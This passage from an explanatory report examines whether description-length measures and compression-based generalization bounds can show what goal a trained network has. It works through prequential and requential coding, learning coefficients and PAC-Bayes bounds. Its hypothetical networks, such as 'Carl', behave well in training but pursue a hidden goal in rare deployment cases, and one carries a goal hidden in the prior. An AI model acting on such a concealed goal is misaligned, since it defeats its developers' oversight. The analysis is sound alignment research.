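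Epiplexity also measures only the amount of structure, not its content, as Finzi and colleagues stress. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) shows a similar problem in an approximation of epiplexity used as a training objective. The paper constructs two internal representations of the same input with identical scores. A simple classifier can sort the inputs perfectly using one representation but does no better than chance using the other. The proof applies to the approximation, not to epiplexity itself, but it is a reason not to infer a network's purpose from a single number. Anna and Carl, the gardeners who know the same botany, could also have equal scores.

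### From complex strategies to complex goals

Finzi and colleagues apply their argument to AlphaZero, the chess system on which the example network is modelled. A program for minimax search is short but needs far more time to run than any player has. A player with limited time needs to know a lot about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, and AlphaZero's network stores this knowledge in tens of millions of weights. On their account, the computation produced this information, even though the rules of chess and the training code are short.

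The paper measures structure in data and models, not goals. The step from complex strategies to complex goals is this report's inference, and it holds only if the network comes to pursue some of its strategies for their own sake.

For example, suppose a chess network has learned to protect its queen. If it gives up the queen whenever it calculates that doing so wins the game, then protecting the queen is only a means to winning. The goal of winning, together with what the network has learned about chess, still predicts its behaviour, and the goal remains about 100 bytes long. But if the network keeps the queen even when it calculates that a sacrifice would win, an accurate description of its goal must mention the queen. A network with thousands of such drives could have a learned goal with no short description that anyone could use. The drives would still follow from the training program,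 so the upper limit of about 480,000 bits would still apply, but working them out from the code could require the full year of self-play.

Some goals have a short description even for an observer with very little time to compute. Winning at chess is one, because the 100-byte check for checkmate runs in an instant. Carl's goal of taking the orchids is another, however elaborate his plans are.

Even an observer who has the weights may lack the time to identify the goal. The 80,000-bit procedure from the previous section could take longer to run than anyone can wait. A limit on the length of the goal would then be correct but of little help to developers who need to know the network's goal before they deploy it.

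## Measuring how much information trained weights hold

The tightest limit so far for the language model with a billion weights was the size of its file, 16 billion bits. But the file is the same size before and after training, so its size doesn't measure how much the network has learned. Researchers have developed several better measures. Some give an upper bound on the length of the network's shortest description, while others give only an estimate of that length or a quantity that tends to rise and fall with it. Their totals for one network can differ by a factor of ten or more, mainly because they describe different things.

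### File size and quantization

The simplest description of a network is a list of its weights. At 32 bits each, 100 million weights take 3.2 billion bits. Quantization shortens the list by rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values. With 16 permitted values, each weight takes 4 bits and the list shrinks to 400 million bits. According to *Requential Coding*, the best methods reach 4 bits or fewer per weight with only a minor loss of performance. The length of the shorter list is an upper bound on the complexity of the rounded network, but not quite on that of the original, because the two may behave differently on unusual inputs.

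Even a weight rounded to one of two values takes one bit to store, so the list of rounded weights grows with the number of weights, however little the network has learned. A network with billions of weights trained on only a few examples has a short description, its training program, but rounding the weights can't produce that description.

One way around this is to let training move the weights only along a few randomly chosen directions. A seed can generate the directions, so the description only needs to include how far the weights move along each one. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used earlier results to compare this method with ordinary training on handwritten digit recognition. The restricted network's weights took 9,280 bits, against 8.6 million bits for an ordinary network stored at 32 bits per weight. The restricted network was less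 accurate, at 90 percent compared with 98.4 percent.

### Prequential coding

Prequential coding encodes the training data instead of the weights. The statistician Philip Dawid introduced the prequential approach in 1984, and Blier and Ollivier applied it to deep networks.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of images, but only the sender has the labels. They start with identical untrained networks and the same training code. The sender encodes the first few labels using the network's predictions, so a label with predicted probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. The receiver decodes these labels, and both train their networks on them in exactly the same way. The sender then encodes the next few labels using the improved predictions, and they repeat this until the receiver has all the labels. The receiver can then train an exact copy of the final network without being sent any weights.

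Listing the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits takes 199,000 bits without a network. Blier and Ollivier's prequential code encoded the same labels in 4,100 bits, and the resulting network recognised 99.5 percent of new digits. Given the images and the training code, the network's conditional complexity is therefore at most about 4,100 bits. The compressed weights of a digit network from earlier work took more than 400,000 bits. On a harder set of 50,000 small colour photographs, the prequential code took 45,300 bits, compared with 166,000 without a network.

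A language model has to predict the text itself, so the sender must encode all of it. The total number of bits sent is the area under the loss curve, where the loss is the number of bits needed to encode each new token when it arrives. This is a practical version of the limit set by the training program, in which the network compresses its own training data. It is an upper bound on the network's complexity, but usually a very loose one, because it counts the bits that encode every accidental choice of word in the text.

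To remove those accidents, Finzi and colleagues follow earlier work in subtracting the number of bits that the same data would take under the final network. If Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on item Zᵢ, and P_M is the final network, the estimate is:

Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

On a graph, this is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. The table gives an invented example with four blocks of 1,000 tokens each.

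| Block | Loss per token on arrival | Loss per token under the final network | Difference for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 bits | 3 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 2 | 5 bits | 3 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 3 | 4 bits | 3 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 4 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Total | 20,000 bits | 12,000 bits | 8,000 bits |

The estimate is 8,000 bits. If training continued for another million tokens without any improvement, the complete code would grow by 3 million bits, but the estimate would stay the same.

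### Why the subtraction is only an estimate

A receiver can rebuild both the data and the network from the 20,000-bit message in the example. But no part of that message describes the network alone, so nobody can send just the 8,000 bits.

A theorem called the symmetry of information justifies the subtraction. It states that, apart from small terms, K(network) = K(network and data) − K(data given network). Finzi and colleagues point out that both measured lengths are only upper bounds on the quantities in the theorem, and the difference between two upper bounds may not be one. Suppose the shortest description of the network and data together is 19,000 bits, and a cleverer use of the network would encode the data in 9,000. The network's complexity would then be about 10,000 bits, so the estimate of 8,000 would be too low. The theorem also places no limit on running time, so even if a program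 of the estimated length exists, it may be too slow to count towards epiplexity.

The estimate now has a firmer basis for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that, on average, it is an upper bound on a particular description length of these networks' trained weights.

In the simplest case, the seed and the images are fixed. The labels then determine the trained network, so describing the network can't take more bits on average than describing the labels. If the final network predicts the labels almost perfectly, the subtracted term is close to zero, so the estimate is almost the whole length of the prequential code for the labels. The description length in the theorem assumes a code based on how likely training is to produce each network as the labels vary, and nobody could write down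 that code in practice. The proof also doesn't cover a language model that reads its text once and still needs several bits for each token.

### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* replaces the estimate with an actual code for a network. It uses a teacher network that trains on real data and a student network that trains only on text it has generated itself. At each step, the student uses a known seed to generate a numbered series of candidate batches. The encoder picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities. It records that batch's number, and the student trains on the batch.

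The length of each record depends on how much the two networks disagree. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the teacher gives an output x the probability Q(x) and the student gives it P(x), the divergence is:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₓ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)]

Suppose a batch consists of ten coin tosses. The student predicts a fair coin, but the teacher has learned that the coin always lands heads. The divergence is 10 bits. The student has to generate about 1,024 candidates on average to get one that is all heads, and writing down a number of that size takes about 10 bits. If the coin is fair and both networks predict that, the divergence is zero and the encoder can accept the first candidate. A prequential code would still use 10 bits to record how the ten tosses landed.

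The expected length of the whole code is at most

Σₜ [KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)) + 5.21]

where t counts the training steps. In the example with ten heads, the last two terms would add about 12 bits to the 10. For batches of a million tokens they are negligible, and the length is essentially the sum of the divergences. This is roughly the area between the student's loss curve and the teacher's.

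The encoding is valid because a receiver can rebuild the student exactly from the recorded numbers, the seed, the starting network and the training code, without the teacher or the real data. The encoding's length is therefore an upper bound on the student's complexity, apart from the few things that the sender and receiver share.

Nobody sends networks this way, because the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit of divergence. Researchers instead calculate the code's length by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. For a network with 100 million weights, the actual code would have an estimated 99 percent chance of being within 1 percent of the calculated length.

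The results no longer depend on the number of weights as they do with quantization. Among networks that reached the same loss, the code became shorter as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. Larger networks learn more from each example, so the teacher has less to correct. Part of the reduction comes from the extra computation that larger networks use, and the paper suggests that the same computation might also compress the small networks further.

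The code has two limitations for studying goals. It only grows during training, so it still counts information the student has since forgotten. It also describes the student, not the teacher. A student that learned from Carl's work in the spring would reproduce his watering and pruning, but it might end up caring about the plants, as Anna does. A short code for the student therefore doesn't prove that the teacher's goal is simple.

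### The local learning coefficient

Another approach is to examine how precisely the weights need to be set. If a unit's outgoing connections all have a weight of zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing what the network does, so a description of the network doesn't need to specify them. The more freedom the weights have, the fewer bits it takes to describe a network that performs just as well.

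Urdshals, Lau and colleagues make this precise in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same behaviour. They consider the space of all weight settings and the part of it where the network's predictions are within a tolerance ε of the target. If that part takes up 1/1,024 of the space, specifying it takes 10 bits. This resembles the earlier case of drawing random weights until a network fits its examples.

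As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume of acceptable settings. For small ε, the volume is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The number λ is the learning coefficient, and the multiplicity m is a whole number that contributes a smaller correction. When m is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, which adds λ bits to the description. When λ is small, the acceptable region shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases, so the network takes fewer bits to specify.

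The right tolerance depends on the amount of data. Predictions that are off by ε cost about nε extra bits over n examples, so a tolerance much finer than 1/n uses more bits on the weights than it saves on the data. Setting ε in proportion to 1/n leads to the paper's main theorem. If some setting of the weights matches the source of the data exactly, there is a two-part code whose length exceeds that of the ideal code by

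λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

The ideal code is the one someone could use if they already knew the true probabilities, so the excess is the code length needed to learn and describe them.

A model with d weights that all have to be exactly right has λ = d/2, so with two such weights λ is 1. If one of the two can take any value, λ falls to 1/2, and the paper draws a more irregular case in which it is 1/4. For a million examples, log₂ n is about 20, so the leading term is 20, 10 or 5 bits, even though the network has two weights in all three cases. For a neural network, λ is smaller than d/2, and sometimes far smaller.

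The local learning coefficient applies the same idea to the region around one trained network. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it by randomly varying the weights near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises on average. A small rise indicates that the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss much.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the estimates on models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved many copies during training. For each saved copy, they found the smallest number of permitted values per weight that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Copies with a higher estimated coefficient needed more values. Over much of training the relationship was nearly linear, and a straight line accounted for 98 percent of the variation among the copies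 included in the fit.

The agreement is good evidence that the estimates measure something real, since the two procedures are quite different. But it doesn't confirm the formula in detail, because the paper's informal argument implies a straight line for the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of permitted values, while the line was fitted to the number of values itself. The two relationships are hard to tell apart over a limited range.

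The local learning coefficient is best treated as a proxy for complexity. The theorem assumes independent examples, describes what happens as their number grows, and includes a bounded term of unknown size. Estimates of the coefficient also depend on the sampling procedure's settings, and Urdshals and colleagues expect the estimates to differ from the true values.

### Memorization capacity

Memorization capacity is the amount of patternless data that a network can store. *How much can language models memorize?*, a paper by John Morris and colleagues first released in 2025, separates the information a network stores about a particular dataset from what it has learned about the process that produced the data. Random sequences have no general pattern to learn, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The team trained hundreds of language models with 500,000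 to 1.5 billion weights. As the datasets grew, the networks memorized more until they reached capacity, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

Unlike the other measures, these experiments give a lower bound on how much information a network's weights hold. Coin tosses almost certainly have no short description, so a network that can reproduce them can't have one either. For a network trained on ordinary text, though, the capacity only indicates how much information the weights could hold, not how much they do hold.

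Measured capacity isn't always 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that networks store 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, even after each weight is rounded to 8 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight on a task with random labels. The result also depends on how researchers count. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) describes its figures as lower bounds, partly because its measure ignores sequences that a network has only partly learned.

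The amount of training also matters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, note that Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Basareh and colleagues showed their own networks each fact up to 40,000 times. The facts were random triples in the style of "Paris, capital of, France", and the team looked for the smallest width (the number of values a network uses to represent each token) that let a network memorize all of them. This width grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts. It grew much faster when the team tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done.

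This result implies a much smaller capacity per weight when every weight is counted. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts, each naming one of 16,640 possible objects, which makes about 700,000 bits. The main part of the network had only 4,617 weights, so storing all the facts there would have required about 150 bits per weight. The other 99 percent of the weights were in a table with a separate row for every entity. Counting all the weights, Basareh and colleagues found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight for their six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off.

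They also tested facts that follow a pattern. In one dataset, whenever A was related to B, B was related to A in the same way, as with siblings. After thorough tuning, networks needed less width to learn these facts than to learn random ones. A network that has found a pattern needs to store less information to recall the same facts, so the number of facts it can recall doesn't measure the information in its weights.

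### One network, several totals

*Requential Coding* compares several of these measures on networks with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens. The table adds the memorization capacity of a network this size, calculated at 3.6 bits per weight.

| Measure | Total | What the total describes |
|---|---|---|
| List of weights at 32 bits | 3.2 billion bits | The exact network |
| List of weights at 4 bits | 400 million bits | A rounded copy |
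| Complete prequential code | More than 3.2 billion bits | The network and its training data |
| Prequential estimate | Well above the requential code | The network, but only as an estimate |
| Requential code | Less than 400 million bits | A student that imitates the network |
| Memorization capacity | 360 million bits | Room for random data |

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 32 saves 2.8 billion bits. Most of the bits in the 32-bit version therefore have almost no effect on the network's performance, although an exact copy would need them.

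The complete prequential code is larger than the file because it has to reproduce the training data exactly. At an average of 4 bits per token, for example, 2 billion tokens take 8 billion bits, and most of that is unpredictable detail that the network never learns. Subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final network removes this detail, but the result is still much larger than the requential code. The prequential estimate counts the full gap between the current network and the final one at every step, even though a network can improve only slightly at a time. In requential coding, the teacher is always only slightly better than the student, so each step adds only the bits needed for the next improvement.

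The capacity of 360 million bits is close to the size of the 4-bit file only by coincidence. The capacity is how much such a network could memorize after many passes over random data, while the file size is the space a rounded copy of the weights takes up. Neither measures how much this network learned from its 2 billion tokens.

For language models trained on the amount of text that makes the best use of their computing budget, the requential code uses about 1 bit per weight. The billion-weight model would then take about a billion bits instead of 16 billion. That is still enough to store 2,000 of the novels from the earlier example, so the better measure rules out hardly any more goals than file size did.

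### Goals, knowledge and skill

All these measures produce one total for the whole network, without separating the bits that encode a goal from the bits that encode knowledge or skill. Comparing the totals of two networks doesn't solve the problem. If Carlsmith is right that about 50 bits are enough to aim a knowledgeable network at one concept instead of another, the difference is far too small to detect. An uncertainty of 1 percent in a code of 100 million bits is a million bits, which is 20,000 times as large as those 50 bits.

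More precise measurement wouldn't be enough either. The prequential estimate, the requential code and the local learning coefficient all depend on how well a network predicts data like its training data, so a goal affects them only if it affects those predictions. If a change to the weights turned Anna into Carl without affecting the training loss, the local learning coefficient would count that change as part of the freedom that a description can ignore. If Anna and Carl were networks that had made the same predictions throughout training, their loss curves and prequential estimates would be identical.

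## What compression bounds guarantee about generalization

A network with a short description can't have memorized much of a large training set. Statisticians use this fact to prove generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training examples. The derivation of these bounds shows why they don't extend to goals. Developers therefore can't use them to infer from good behaviour in training and a short description that a network has learned the intended goal.

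### Deriving the bound

Suppose a network h has a loss of 0 on each example it gets right and 1 on each example it gets wrong. Its training error R̂(h) is the fraction of the n training examples that it gets wrong. Its true error R(h) is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The training examples and the new example must be independent draws from the same distribution.

If someone chose the network before seeing the data, its errors on n examples are like heads in n tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that R(h) exceeds R̂(h) by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With a million examples, we can be 95 percent confident that R(h) is no more than about 0.12 percentage points above R̂(h).

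But training chooses the network after seeing the data, and among enough candidates some will fit by luck. The inequality therefore has to hold for every candidate at once. By the union bound, the probability that it fails for at least one candidate is at most the sum of the candidates' individual failure probabilities. To keep that sum within δ, we allow each candidate h a failure probability of δ · 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is its description length in bits. The weights 2^(−L(h)) form a simplicity prior and add up to at most 1, so the failure probabilities add up to at most δ.

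Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to a candidate's allowance and solving for t gives the Occam bound, named after Occam's razor. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose a network compresses to 10,000 bits and is trained on a million examples, and we want a bound that holds with 95 percent confidence, so δ is 0.05. The description contributes 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,931, and the confidence level contributes about 3. Dividing the total of 6,934 by two million and taking the square root gives 0.059, so the true error exceeds the training error by at most 5.9 percentage points. If the training error is 2 percent, the true error is at most 7.9 percent.

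Halving the gap the bound allows takes four times as many examples or a description a quarter as long. When the description reaches about 2.9 bits per example, the bound allows a gap of 100 percentage points and is useless.

The choice of language matters much less here than it did for comparing goals. A language that makes the description 300 bits longer raises the gap only from 5.9 to 6.0 points. The bound holds for any prior fixed before the data are seen, even an inaccurate one, though a poor choice makes the gap larger. A small gap is therefore evidence only that this network is compressible, not that training favours simple networks in general.

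### The PAC-Bayes form

A more general version covers a random choice among networks. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The prior P is a distribution over networks that someone fixes before seeing the data. The posterior Q is any distribution over networks, and it may depend on the data. Despite its name, it doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give a version that goes back to David McAllester. With probability at least 1 − δ,

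E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

Here E_Q is the average over networks drawn from Q, and KL is the divergence from the previous section, now with natural logarithms. If Q always picks the same network, KL is at most L(h) ln 2 and the result is almost the Occam bound. If instead 1,024 networks with 10,000-bit descriptions do equally well and Q picks evenly among them, the divergence corresponds to only 9,990 bits, because the 10 bits that would single out one of the 1,024 aren't needed.

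### Guarantees for image classifiers

Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees no better accuracy than random guessing. For a long time all bounds for deep networks were vacuous, because they grew with the number of weights. According to Lotfi and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound in 2017, for a two-class version of handwritten digit recognition.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) showed in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* that standard compression software was enough to get a non-vacuous bound. For the usual ten-digit task, they removed all but 1.5 percent of a network's 431,000 weights and rounded the rest to 16 values. They also subtracted the bits that specified weights more precisely than the network needed, which is the PAC-Bayes saving just described. This left about 51,000 bits and guaranteed an error of at most 46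 percent, compared with 90 percent for random guessing.

ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was much harder. The compressed network took 2.9 million bits to describe, and the bound guaranteed an error of at most 96.5 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for random guessing. The square-root formula would have added 91 points to the training error of 35 percent, giving a vacuous bound above 100 percent, so Zhou and colleagues used a version by Olivier Catoni that is tighter when descriptions are long.

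Lotfi and colleagues got much shorter descriptions by combining the random-directions method from the previous section with training that used rounded values. They described their digit network in about 3,000 bits, and the guaranteed maximum error fell from 46 to 11.6 percent. The maximum was 58.2 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and still 93.5 percent on ImageNet.

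Both teams checked whether compressibility reflects real structure in the data by training networks on randomly relabelled images, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained with a larger share of random labels lost accuracy sooner as they removed weights. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled all the labels, the upper bound on error was 100 percent however they compressed the network.

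These guarantees apply to the compressed network, not the original. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, bound the error of networks exactly as trained. They sort images into 200 groups by similarity and calculate a penalty from the number of training images in each group. For one large network with a training error of 3.5 percent, the bound is 30.0 percent and the measured test error is 20.3 percent.

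However, the theorem can't be correct as stated. Its penalty depends only on the data and the groups, so with the best grouping it is 26.5 points for both this network and the much smaller ResNet-50. The penalty would be the same for a lookup table that stores the label of every training image and answers wrongly for every other image. The table's training error is zero, so the theorem would limit its true error to 26.5 percent, but its true error is close to 100 percent. The table is a counterexample because the theorem lets the model depend on the training data in any way. The Occam bound avoids this problem by counting the table's length. Labels from 1,000 categories take about 10 bits per image, well above the 2.9 bits per image at which the bound becomes useless.

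Developers who only want to know an unmodified network's error can use a held-out test instead of a compression bound. With 50,000 test images that played no part in choosing the network, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the measured error is, with high probability, within about 0.5 percentage points of the true error. Compression bounds are useful mainly as explanations, because they show that a short description of the network is enough to account for its good performance on new examples.

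### Guarantees for language models

The loss of a language model, in bits per token, has no upper limit, because a network can give the actual next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) limited the loss by mixing a small share of random guessing into the network's predictions. With a 1 percent share and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the loss on any token is at most about 22 bits. If the possible losses span a range of width Δ, the gap in the Occam bound is Δ times as large as it is for a range of width 1.

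Tokens in a text also depend on one another, so they don't count as independent examples. The same paper therefore treated each document as one example. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the network needed a very short description, and it often produced ungrammatical text.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) used Azuma's inequality, which is related to Hoeffding's but allows each item in a sequence to depend on the earlier ones. Every token could therefore count as an example. With up to 1.2 trillion tokens, the bounds allowed much longer descriptions of a network, so rounding the weights of ordinary networks after training compressed them enough. The table gives the loss that each method guarantees.

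| Network | Unit that counts as an example | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, without special compression | Document | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, compressed during training | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded after training | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, rounded to 2 bits each | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
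| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, rounded to 2 bits each | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The first network predicts text far better than the second, with a measured loss on new text of 4.35 bits compared with 10.53. Its guarantee is worse only because its description is so long. Similarly, the largest LLaMA2 network has a weaker guarantee than the smallest.

The token-level guarantees cover less than the document-level ones because they keep the training contexts fixed and redraw only the next token. They don't apply to other contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that they are still informative, because many different tokens could follow most contexts and a network can't succeed by memorizing the ones that did. In GPT-2 networks of different sizes, an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 97.9 percent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This correlation is evidence about typical tasks, but it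 doesn't prove anything about new contexts.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, made the token-level penalty smaller. Its main term is proportional to the network's description length in bits divided by the number of training tokens, rather than to the square root of that ratio. In their example, a network with 3-bit weights and 20 training tokens per weight has a gap of at most about 2.6 bits per token. Its training loss is about 2.9 bits per token, and guessing would give a loss of about 15.6.

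The shorter descriptions in *Requential Coding* reduce the guaranteed gap further. With 20 tokens per weight, going from 4 bits per weight to 1 cuts the main term from about 2.2 bits per token to about 0.5. The guarantee also improves as networks and their data grow together, because the code length per weight falls. If that trend continued indefinitely, the guaranteed gap would shrink to zero. Training a network repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens kept lowering the training loss, but the guarantee was best after about one pass. These results apply to the student network that the code describes.

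The bounds now cover reinforcement learning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies training in which a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code. Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights, and counted only the bits needed to describe how training changed it. To keep that description short, they trained one network freely, then taught a second to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The second network kept 84 to 97 percent of the first's performance.

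A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so Zhu and colleagues treated the random numbers behind each answer as part of the input. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percent higher than the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 percent lower than that of the compressed, fine-tuned model. In mathematics, with 456,285 questions, the penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points, which implies that it took roughly 6,000 bits to describe the change to the model.

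### Two goals with the same guarantee

True error is an average over the training distribution, so the bound excludes a wrong goal only if that goal causes mistakes often enough on that distribution. Suppose a gardening network compresses to 10,000 bits and makes no mistakes on a million examples. Its true error is then at most 5.9 percent. If rainy weeks make up 10 percent of the examples, the network can't share Ben's goal of wet soil, because it would then make a mistake every rainy week and its error would be at least 10 percent.

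Suppose that in one case in a million the network has the greenhouse key and can take the orchids, and that a network with Carl's goal behaves exactly like one with Anna's in every other case. If Carlsmith's estimate of 50 bits applies, Carl's network might take 10,050 bits and Anna's 10,000. There is a 37 percent chance that a million training examples include no case where the network has the key and can take the orchids, and then both networks have zero training error.

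| | Network with Anna's goal | Network with Carl's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 10,000 bits | 10,050 bits |
| Training error | 0 | 0 |
| Guaranteed limit on true error | 5.89 percent | 5.90 percent |
| Actual true error | 0 | 0.0001 percent |

Both guarantees are correct and practically identical. The true errors are far below the limits, so the bound is no evidence against Carl's network. But if developers deploy it for 100 million tasks, it will have about 100 opportunities to take the orchids.

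A better formula doesn't remove the problem. A network with a true error of ε passes n examples without a mistake with probability at most e^(−εn). Repeating the derivation with this probability gives a tighter limit for networks with no training errors:

R(h) ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For the network with Anna's goal, the limit falls from 5.9 to 0.69 percent. Developers would need about 6.9 billion examples to lower it to one in a million. Those would include roughly 6,900 cases in which the network had the key, so the bound can rule out a rare failure only after the network has been tested for it thousands of times in training.

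The error can also grow if some situations become more common after training. If they become up to r times as common, the true error can be up to r times as large, so a limit of 5.9 percent is useless once r reaches 17. If the network has the key in one in ten deployment cases, the error of Carl's network rises from 0.0001 to 10 percent. If training never included the key, r has no limit, so the bound no longer limits the error. In Ben's original story, the dry spring contained no rainy weeks, so no number of such springs could have distinguished his goal from Anna's.

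### What a bound on goals would require

One remedy is to change the distribution so that it includes situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail in a new domain without labelled examples from it. If those examples played no part in choosing the network, the bound on the gap has no penalty for description length, only a Hoeffding term. With 10,000 labelled examples, that term is about 1.2 percentage points whether the network takes a thousand bits or a trillion to describe, so simplicity contributes nothing to the guarantee.

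A compression bound's guarantee holds only if the labelled examples come from the situations that matter. For example, if Carl can tell a fake greenhouse key from a real one, we can't infer what he will do with the real key from how he behaves with fake ones.

Developers could also change the loss that the guarantee covers, because the bounds work for any loss with a limited range, even one that training didn't use. For database queries, Zhu and colleagues trained with a three-level reward, but their guarantee covered plain accuracy. In principle, a loss could penalise any action that serves the wrong goal, but someone has to recognise those actions, including ones that look helpful when the network takes them.

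Giving rare disasters more weight doesn't help by itself. If an ordinary mistake counts as 1 and losing the orchids counts as a million, the loss has a range of a million. The gap of 0.059 then becomes about 59,000, while the rare case adds only 1 on average to the loss of Carl's network.

Simplicity enters the bound through the prior, and a different prior could make the description more relevant to goals. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts concepts instead of weights. Choosing up to P concepts from a dictionary of m takes at most P ln(em/P) nats, where e is about 2.718. For 100 concepts out of 10,000, that is about 810 bits. The bound has further terms for the loss from describing the network this way. A prior over concepts is closer to the language people use to state goals, but the result still limits only average loss.

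A goal can also be hidden in the prior. The bound in Zhu and colleagues counts only the bits needed to describe changes to the original model, so if that model already had Carl's goal, keeping it would add no bits. Lotfi and colleagues found a similar problem with priors built from part of the training data. Such priors give impressive guarantees, such as at most 40.9 percent error on ImageNet, but nearly all the learning has already happened in the prior, and the bound doesn't explain any of that learning.

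Giving Carl's goal a very low prior weight only raises the upper bound on the error of a network that has it. Such a network can still make no mistakes in training, so the low weight doesn't show that a network lacks the goal. To infer that Carl's goal is unlikely, we would need a prior that matches how often training produces each goal. The Occam bound holds without such a prior, so a successful bound is no evidence that anyone has found one.

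## What counts as a network's goal

Measuring the length of a goal requires identifying the goal first. The limit of 480,000 bits on the chess network's goal assumed a procedure that takes in the weights and outputs the goal, but researchers disagree about what such a procedure should look for. It could look for an objective stored inside the network, the reward function that most compactly explains the network's behaviour, or only patterns in what the network tends to do. These can differ for the same network.

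### An objective represented inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines goals by a network's internal workings. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. When training produces a network that searches, Hubinger and colleagues call the network's objective the mesa-objective. The programmers don't write this objective. It arises during training and only has to produce good performance there.

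"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Its objective could be to reach a door or to reach something red, and either would earn full reward in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the first objective would lead the agent to a door and the second to a red object. Anyone who could read the agent's objective could predict where it would go.

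A network's goal is hard to read. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that the word "optimizer" had no general, precise definition. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that search is neither necessary nor sufficient for a goal. Many people pursue goals without consulting a goal built into the brain, and an agent that searches for actions whose names begin with the letter A has a represented objective but isn't trying to achieve anything.

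### The shortest explanation of the behaviour

Another approach is to infer the objective from everything the system does. Taken literally, this gives every object a goal. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a bottle cap maximizes a reward function that gives 1 for behaving exactly as the cap does and 0 for anything else. That function doesn't explain the cap's behaviour, because it already contains a full description of it.

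Campolo's proposal avoids this by requiring a short description. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. For a maze with 10,000 squares and four possible moves from each, an arbitrary policy takes 20,000 bits to list, and for a maze with a million squares it takes 2 million. But if we don't count the map's length, the same short program describes the policy of heading for the exit in both mazes. The program gives the exit a reward of 1 and every other square a small penalty, then finds the moves that earn the most reward. If the rewards follow no pattern, the reward function is about as long as the list of moves, and it isn't a goal in any useful sense.

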